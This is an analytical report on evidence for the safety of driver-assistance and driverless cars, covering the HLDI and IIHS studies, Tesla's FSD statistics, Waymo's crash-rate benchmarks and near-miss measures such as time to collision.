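Insurance claims don't depend on a carmaker's choice of statistics. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works alongside IIHS, studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) summarises how HLDI found that cars with driver-assistance features compared with cars that had none of them on claims for damage to other people's property.

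| Features on the car | Nissan Rogue | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 25% fewer claims |
| The same plus lane centering, making it Level 2 | No further reduction | No further reduction |

The extra reduction for BMWs with adaptive cruise control may have come from their emergency braking. Cicchino found that these cars also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds on some models.

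HLDI's data didn't show whether the Level 2 system was on or what kind of road the car was on. A drop in freeway crashes would be hard to detect among many low-speed scrapes, so Cicchino looked for a benefit that the claims data might have missed. She took police reports on the same models from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and kept only the crashes a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She then compared crash rates on freeways and on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

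The table compares Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, with Rogues that had only the crash-avoidance feature for the type of crash being studied. That feature was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for crashes involving drifting out of the lane.

| Crash type | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
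| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The reductions were at least as large on slow roads as on freeways, even though drivers rarely use ProPILOT on slow roads and its lane centering works there only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners probably caused most of the reduction on slow roads, and it could have done the same on freeways, so the freeway results alone don't show that ProPILOT works.

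Headlights may partly explain the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights, and on freeways in the dark they had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes. IIHS has found that headlights of that quality reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they can't account for the whole gap. People who paid for the optional system may also have been more careful drivers.

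The slow-road result is strong but not decisive evidence, because Cicchino had the cars' total mileage without a breakdown by type of road. Suppose owners with ProPILOT did 60% of their miles on freeways and other owners did 50%. Per total mile, the ProPILOT owners would have 20% more freeway crashes and 20% fewer crashes elsewhere, even if both groups were equally safe on each type of road. ProPILOT would then look worse on freeways than it was and better on slow roads, so it could have a real freeway benefit that doesn't show up in the data.

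For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes. Cars with the Level 2 system had 11% fewer of these on freeways than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the margin of error ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. The BMW and Nissan systems were both early designs, and Rogues with ProPILOT had only 69 lane-departure crashes on freeways. IIHS is justified in calling Level 2 a convenience rather than a safety feature until better evidence appears, but these studies don't show that newer systems have no benefit.

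There is much better evidence that features that intervene only in an emergency prevent crashes. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues without it. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that combinations of such features reduced insurance claims by up to 39%.

A Level 2 system uses similar sensors but has to prevent crashes that these features would miss. It also has few crashes to prevent if drivers use it mainly on highways. Cicchino calculates that rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of all police-reported crashes in 2021.

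### Newer hands-free systems

Independent evidence on newer hands-free systems is thin and mixed. Cicchino cites two studies of General Motors' Super Cruise, which works on mapped highways. Leslie and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference in freeway crash risk between GM cars with and without it. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that drivers had fewer hard-braking events with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Fewer hard-braking events suggest a benefit, but they don't necessarily mean fewer crashes, and a system that fails to brake for a hazard also produces no hard-braking event.

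LeBlanc and colleagues also found that Super Cruise had never been used in 28% of the cars that had it. Such low use would have made any effect look smaller in a comparison like Leslie's.

GM itself makes the much stronger claim that it has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Koopman points out that at-fault crashes are only a subset of all crashes. The claim also depends on who assigns fault, and a Level 2 maker can often blame the driver.

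### Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

Tesla has published the most data in support of a Level 2 safety benefit. In February 2026 it reported about 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles. Major collisions are those that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the baselines for comparison, and FSD's apparent advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

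| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 8 times |
| Manual driving in Teslas without active safety features | 855,000 | 6 times |
| Manual driving in Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The comparison with all US drivers is the least useful. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features found in new cars of any make. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* describes a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. Even Teslas with neither FSD nor active safety features had a crash rate 23%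 below the national figure, so part of the gap must come from the drivers, the roads or how crashes were counted.

The last row is the relevant comparison for a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, because the car's active safety features work with or without it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe, breaks that comparison down by road type. The figures are major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

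| Road | Manual with active safety | FSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |
| All roads together | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% lower |

Drivers did 63% of their FSD miles on highways but only 46% of their manual miles, so road mix inflates the 61% advantage. The FSD miles would have produced about 750 major collisions at the manual rate for each kind of road, but Tesla counted 382, or 49% fewer. Road mix therefore explains much less of the advantage than it did for Autopilot, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

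FSD miles and manual miles may still differ within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose 15% of manual miles on a given type of road are difficult, because of ice or glare for instance, and each difficult mile is ten times as risky as an easy one. If only 5% of FSD miles are difficult, FSD will show 38% fewer crashes per mile even if it prevents none. Koopman notes reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which would leave some of the hardest miles to the human driver.

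The cars and drivers may differ too. Tesla's FSD figures cover only cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla states no such limit for the manual group. Owners who use FSD may also already be safer drivers. In the Nissan study, cars with the Level 2 system had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on roads where drivers hardly used it, so a gap nearly as large as Tesla's can arise for reasons other than use of the system.

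Koopman and the senators also object to how Tesla decides which crashes to count against FSD. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets a driver into trouble and she takes over eight seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. To erase the whole 49% advantage, about 350 more major collisions would have to fall between the two limits, nearly as many as the 382 Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, so the shorter limit probably accounts for only part of the advantage.

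Tesla may also miss some of the worst crashes, because an impact can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes where Tesla says it received no data. Missing crashes are a serious flaw when Tesla compares its cars with all US drivers, but they matter less when both groups are Teslas, since crashes during manual driving can destroy the same equipment.

Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that FSD might even turn out to be more dangerous in a fair comparison. The breakdown by road makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, and a real benefit is more plausible for FSD than it was for Autopilot. But nobody can say how much of the 49% difference is due to FSD until someone compares similar drivers in similar conditions.

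Tesla's European figures are more recent but cover far fewer miles. EVWire (2026) reports that from 10 April to 26 July 2026, FSD had no collisions in 26 million highway miles across five countries. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, FSD would have had about nine, and chance alone would rarely produce zero. But the FSD drivers had used the system for 15 weeks at most, and drivers tend to supervise a new system more carefully than a familiar one.

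FSD had only six collisions on other European roads, so one or two more would noticeably change the rate. According to EVWire, Tesla's claimed overall advantage fell from 5.2 times to 4.1 times when the data extended to 24 August.

### What the federal crash reports can show

NHTSA's crash reports provide a partial check on Tesla's statistics, although Tesla writes the reports on its own cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes in July 2026 involving Tesla's driver assistance. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected those four with Autopilot or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more.

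Reports like these can reveal a dangerous pattern, such as repeated crashes in glare, and give NHTSA a reason to investigate. They can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because the agency doesn't require companies to report miles driven. A record number of crashes may only mean that the cars drove more miles than before.

Motorhead argues that FSD has become less safe, because crashes have grown faster than miles. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments rose 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414. But the share of FSD miles driven off highways grew from 36% to 42%, which at Tesla's 2025 crash rates would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if the software hadn't changed. The federal counts also include Autopilot crashes, so dividing them by Tesla's published FSD miles overstates FSD's crash rate.

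Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Tesla routinely withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. According to Senator Markey's letter, no other company does so regularly. Comparing Tesla's crash total with another maker's wouldn't help either, since Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically and some other makers' cars don't.

The records also need cleaning before anyone counts them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* says researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the driverless reports and also removed incidents where the automation wasn't on.

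### Why crash patterns don't give crash rates

The lack of mileage data also limits what researchers can learn from patterns in the reports. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) started with 2,703 federal records from 2021 to July 2024 and kept 2,380 after cleaning. They sorted these into four groups using k-means clustering, an algorithm that puts records with similar features together.

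Three groups were mainly Level 2 cars, mostly Teslas driving straight on highways. The remaining group was mainly Level 4 cars on city streets, where the average speed limit was 28 mph. About 47% of that group's crashes happened at intersections, and 40% of the cars had stopped before the crash. Other vehicles often hit them from behind, usually without setting off an airbag.

Palit and colleagues infer from the intersection crashes that Level 4 "still struggles in mixed traffic". The data can't support this, because where most crashes happen depends on where the cars drive as well as on how dangerous each place is. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, so they would have many of their crashes at intersections even if they handled intersections well. In the road-mix example, the system had 69% of its crashes on highways (0.9 out of 1.3), although highways were four times safer per mile than city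 streets.

The reporting rules partly explain the difference in airbag deployments. An airbag deployment is one of the criteria that make a Level 2 crash reportable, while companies running driverless cars have also had to report minor scrapes. The Level 2 records would therefore contain a larger share of severe crashes even if both kinds of car crashed in the same way.

Palit and colleagues also searched each group for facts that tend to occur together. The strongest association in the Level 4 group was between crashes reported by Zoox, a robotaxi company, and cars made by Toyota. They occurred together about 13 times as often as they would by chance, but only because Zoox was using Toyotas. The clusters depend partly on arbitrary choices, because the researchers turned categories such as weather into numbers and the algorithm treated the gaps between those numbers as real distances.

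The study is more useful for choosing what to test. For example, an engineer could look at crashes in which another driver hit a stopped robotaxi from behind, and check whether the robotaxi had stopped abruptly or somewhere a following driver wouldn't expect.

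## Testing whether Level 4 cars crash less than human drivers

Crash figures for driverless cars avoid the main problem with Tesla's FSD figures, because the driverless system drives every mile and no human can switch it off when the road gets difficult. They are still hard to compare with figures for human drivers, because robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under very different rules. In July 2026, IIHS noted that Waymo publishes its driverless miles and other companies do not, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo's fleet.

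### How to build a fair comparison

The comparison has to start with an outcome that is recorded in much the same way for robotaxis and human-driven cars. Counting all crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are, because their companies have had to report even minor scrapes. Injuries and airbag deployments are better choices. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows that towing is a less objective sign of a bad crash. In federal reports on 2,450 crashes of automated driving systems, tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 cases and removed the other vehicle in 159. Fleets tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the crash only knocked a sensor out of line.

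The human benchmark also has to match the places and road types where the fleet drives. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 2.8 (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2). A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown needs a benchmark of 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2). If it were compared with the citywide rate instead, a fleet exactly as safe as the human drivers around it would appear to crash 71% more often.

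Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match where its own cars drive. It calculates the rate from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets (all roads except freeways). It then divides the map into small squares and weights the human crash rate in each square by how much its cars drive there.

Police records also miss many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 corrects for the missing ones. This correction raises Waymo's human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the corrected benchmark and would be 74% below the uncorrected one.

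The comparison also depends on whether the human benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as bad if the benchmark counts crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper on benchmarks, lists six earlier human benchmarks that did not count crashed vehicles.

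The last step is to divide one rate by the other and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 18% of the benchmark's 3.77, an 82% reduction. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,024. A random count is usually within about twice its square root of the true average. For 183 crashes, that is 27 either way, so the plausible range is 156 to 210 crashes, or a reduction of about 79% to 85%. This range doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes humans fail to report.

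### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, its term for miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares four outcomes with human benchmarks, using a method its researchers published in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
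|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The reduction in serious crashes is estimated from very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With a count of three, the true average could be anything from less than one to nearly nine, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The benchmark for serious crashes isn't corrected for unreported ones, which if anything makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is. But the count could rise later, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

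The injury figures vary a good deal by city.

| City | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 across cities, while the human benchmark more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco, so the size of the reduction in each city depends mostly on the benchmark. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, so an error in its benchmark would affect the overall result more than an error in any other city's.

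Some of the city results for serious crashes are weak evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

### Which crashes remain

The table shows how many injury crashes Waymo had and how many its benchmark predicts, for the crash types where the difference is statistically significant.

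| Type of injury crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
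| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% fewer |

Waymo's cars have almost no intersection crashes, the largest category for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark.

In these crashes, Waymo's cars could be running into the vehicle ahead, or other drivers could be running into them. When two human-driven cars have a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so the benchmark's 169 crashes divide into about 85 of each. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would have about 85 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. Pile-ups make this estimate approximate, but the 48% reduction is about what one would expect if Waymo's cars had nearly stopped hitting others and other drivers kept hitting them at the usual rate.

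The airbag figures fit this explanation. The reduction is much larger for crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car than for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and a rear-end crash tends to set off airbags in the car behind because that car takes the impact at its front.

Jang reaches a similar result without mileage data, by looking only at which vehicle struck the other. Among the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio could mislead if driverless cars brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them. Jang finds no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking,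 since a car that has just braked sharply may still be moving when another vehicle hits it.

### The independent study by IIHS

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding the missing human crashes to the benchmark. *Rise of the machines*, by three IIHS researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), instead removes the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 separate incidents. They dropped 239 because the car was not on a public road, the automation was off, or the event was too minor to call a crash, such as running over small debris. They dropped two more because the descriptions were too limited to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors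 and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver on board. The cars had covered about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both rates exclude freeways.

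| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Striking another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

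Waymo's cars struck other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they struck human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference. The Waymo car was stationary before 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64.

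In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The cyclist figure is almost as uncertain. Teoh and colleagues also point out that federal reports are more likely than police records to include very minor contact with cyclists and pedestrians.

The study's acknowledged weak point is that someone had to judge each narrative, and Waymo wrote the narratives for its own cars. Jang tested how much such narratives leave out by having a language model apply a similar rule to them. Of 512 crashes where another field of the federal record named a police agency, the model classed 240 as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the narrative didn't mention the police.

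Teoh and colleagues classed 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes as not reportable, but some of these may have been misclassified. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes in that class had some police involvement. If the same share applied to Waymo and all of those crashes should have counted, Waymo's total would rise from 64 to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of the 308 should have counted. Counting only the 25 crashes that were definitely reportable would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

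### Where the two methods differ

The two analyses give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% according to Waymo and 81% according to Teoh and colleagues, even though their underlying rates are far apart.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo counts every crash with any reported injury and compares the result with a human rate adjusted upward for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues leave out, for example, a person who complained of pain but then left the scene, and they use the lower human rate from police reports. Each method treats Waymo's cars and human drivers consistently, so the ratios agree. Comparing Waymo's higher rate, 0.67, with the lower human rate, 1.49, would be unfair to Waymo but would still show 55% fewer injury crashes.

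The two human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the human mileage figures for the area changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error in the data, so neither benchmark is reliable.

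Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS rate, adjusted for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, but Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with either one.

The IIHS study's analysis is independent of Waymo, but both studies use crash reports that Waymo filed and miles that Waymo counted.

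### What insurance claims add

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied a different kind of record, third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible for damage or injury. These claims don't depend on the wording of crash reports. They also largely leave out crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, because that driver would usually be liable.

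The first Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of human drivers' cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

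According to Scanlon and colleagues, the human benchmark in these studies is based on where drivers live and combines all types of road. It therefore includes freeways, where Waymo's cars weren't driving. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them probably made Waymo's advantage over human drivers look somewhat smaller.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars may drive on easier roads than the human drivers they are compared with. The location adjustment accounts for differences between neighbourhoods, but not for which streets the cars use within them. Of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 48% happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes (the speed limit was missing for another 24%). This suggests that Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, where collisions do less harm.

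Other conditions may have been harder for Waymo. In the same study, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human ones, and Waymo cites research showing that crash rates are higher late at night. Nobody has human mileage by hour for these streets, so the benchmark can't adjust for time of day. Slow streets could account for some of the 82% difference, but probably not all of it. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results don't cover driving in it.

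The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, which keeps it fair but limits what it covers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Freeways have few pedestrians and no cross traffic, so the near-disappearance of intersection crashes can't be used to predict how safely a robotaxi will drive there, and freeway driving needs its own benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues found that human injury crash rates on freeways ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. Adding freeway miles to Waymo's total while keeping the surface-street benchmark will make its cars look safer than they are.

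Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because a robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%. Jang compares how often crashes lead to injury and attributes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars to empty vehicles.

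Waymo replies that its figures also count injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. The airbag comparison is the better answer because empty seats can't affect it, and it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison.

Empty miles raise a second issue, which airbag data don't resolve. A passenger cares about risk per trip, and an empty car driving to pick her up adds risk for other people on the road. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would be 1.34 instead of 0.67. That would still be 64% below the benchmark, though human taxis also drive empty miles and would need the same adjustment.

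Another criticism is that the average driver is a low standard because the average includes impaired drivers. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate by Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash about two-thirds as often as drivers overall. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's reduction in police-reportable crashes falls from 68% to 52%, and its reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 73%. The estimate is national and may not hold for city streets, but Waymo still appears to crash substantially less than careful drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe, and Waymo's school bus violations illustrate this.

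Waymo supplies the mileage itself, and overstating it would lower all its crash rates, in the IIHS study as well as in its own. But for overstatement to explain the whole difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human benchmark, its cars would have to have driven only about 48 million of the 271 million miles it reported. Waymo also publishes its miles by area and identifies each crash by its federal report number, so outsiders can check parts of the calculation. Requiring every operator to report its miles by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, would be better than relying on one company to publish its data voluntarily.

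The evidence is weakest for deaths. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six in its 271.3 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be clearly low. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes fatal crashes among serious crashes rather than reporting them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the period they studied, but Waymo would have been expected to have only about one at the human rate. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

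Scanlon and colleagues warn against assuming that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, because more fatal crashes involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle coming the other way. Waymo's record is very good on the first two types but inconclusive on head-on crashes, with nine airbag-deployment crashes where the benchmark predicts 13. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulation correctly representing how the other people involved would have behaved.

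All of Waymo's figures also combine several years of software releases. They are good evidence about the fleet's overall record but can't show that the current release is as safe as earlier ones.

### Whether other fleets are as safe

A Level 4 design can be very unsafe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware.Universe is not a commercial robotaxi, and there is no reason to expect Zoox or Tesla to perform like it. But the result shows that Waymo's crash rate is not evidence that Level 4 cars in general are safe.

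Cruise is the only other American operator with a substantial driverless record in the federal data, and it stopped driverless service in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found a higher rate for Cruise than for Waymo. The samples were small, at about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and came from the first years of service. The study's human comparison relied partly on ride-hailing companies' own reports, which Scanlon and colleagues consider too inconsistent for a fair benchmark.

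The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but had no mileage data for those cars, so it could not calculate their crash rate. T-bone collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes, compared with 17% of Waymo's. This difference may only reflect where the cars drove, since 78% of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's.

Jang's method needs no mileage, so it can include Cruise. With Waymo removed, the remaining driverless cars, mostly Cruise's, still rear-ended others about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, though the interval is wide, from 0 to 45. Even a precise figure would not show that Cruise was safe, because a fleet can have a low ratio and still be in too many crashes of both kinds.

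Analysts can also leave Cruise out by accident. In the federal reports, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type when a car has no driver, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting only the reports marked "none" yields 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. An analyst who used only those reports could easily present a finding about Waymo as a finding about driverless cars in general.

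The IIHS study counted 53 Zoox crashes, 10 of them police-reportable. All the crashes it classed as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise cars, so the Zoox crashes happened with a human supervisor on board. They show very little about how Zoox's cars drive alone, and without mileage they can't give a crash rate even for the supervised cars.

Tesla's Robotaxi service began after the IIHS study period. Motorhead's figure of nearly 2 million miles without safety monitors is enough for a rough test of injury crashes but nothing rarer. Over that distance, we would expect six or seven injury crashes at Austin's human benchmark rate and one at Waymo's Austin rate. We would expect only about 0.3 serious crashes at the human benchmark rate, so having none would be almost no evidence of how the service compares with human drivers.

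An analyst would also need to know how many of those miles Tesla's cars drove in each city and decide how to classify the crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. The IIHS method depends on readable crash narratives, so it won't work for any company that withholds them.

American reporting rules don't cover the robotaxis that Chinese companies run in China, so neither Waymo's method nor the IIHS method can assess them from federal data. A fair test would need the operators' mileage, complete crash records and a human benchmark from the same Chinese cities. An American benchmark would be a poor substitute because human crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo calculates that the human injury crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

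## Measuring conflicts instead of crashes

Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so a small fleet could drive for years before anyone learned much from its record of serious crashes. Researchers often count conflicts, or near misses, instead, because they are far more common than crashes. *Ozone* (2026), a research platform that combines recordings of vehicle movements, extracts near misses because ordinary recordings rarely include crashes. A traffic simulation can produce thousands of conflicts in half an hour, and the claim that Level 4 cars already keep conflicts low comes from one such simulation.

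### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

The most common measure of how close a conflict came to a crash is *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. For one car following another, the formula is:

TTC = gap between the cars ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

The gap is the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead. If a 20-metre gap is closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision (TTC) is 2.5 seconds. Analysts often record the lowest TTC in an encounter, because it marks the moment when the cars were closest to colliding.

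The formula applies only while the follower is the faster car. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed have no TTC, although the follower would have almost no time to respond if the leader braked. *New microscopic indicators for evaluating traffic efficiency and safety* (Andreotti and Selpi, 2025) therefore distinguishes TTC, which indicates imminent danger, from headway, which is the time gap between one car and the next. A short headway can mean that a car is tailgating even when its TTC looks safe.

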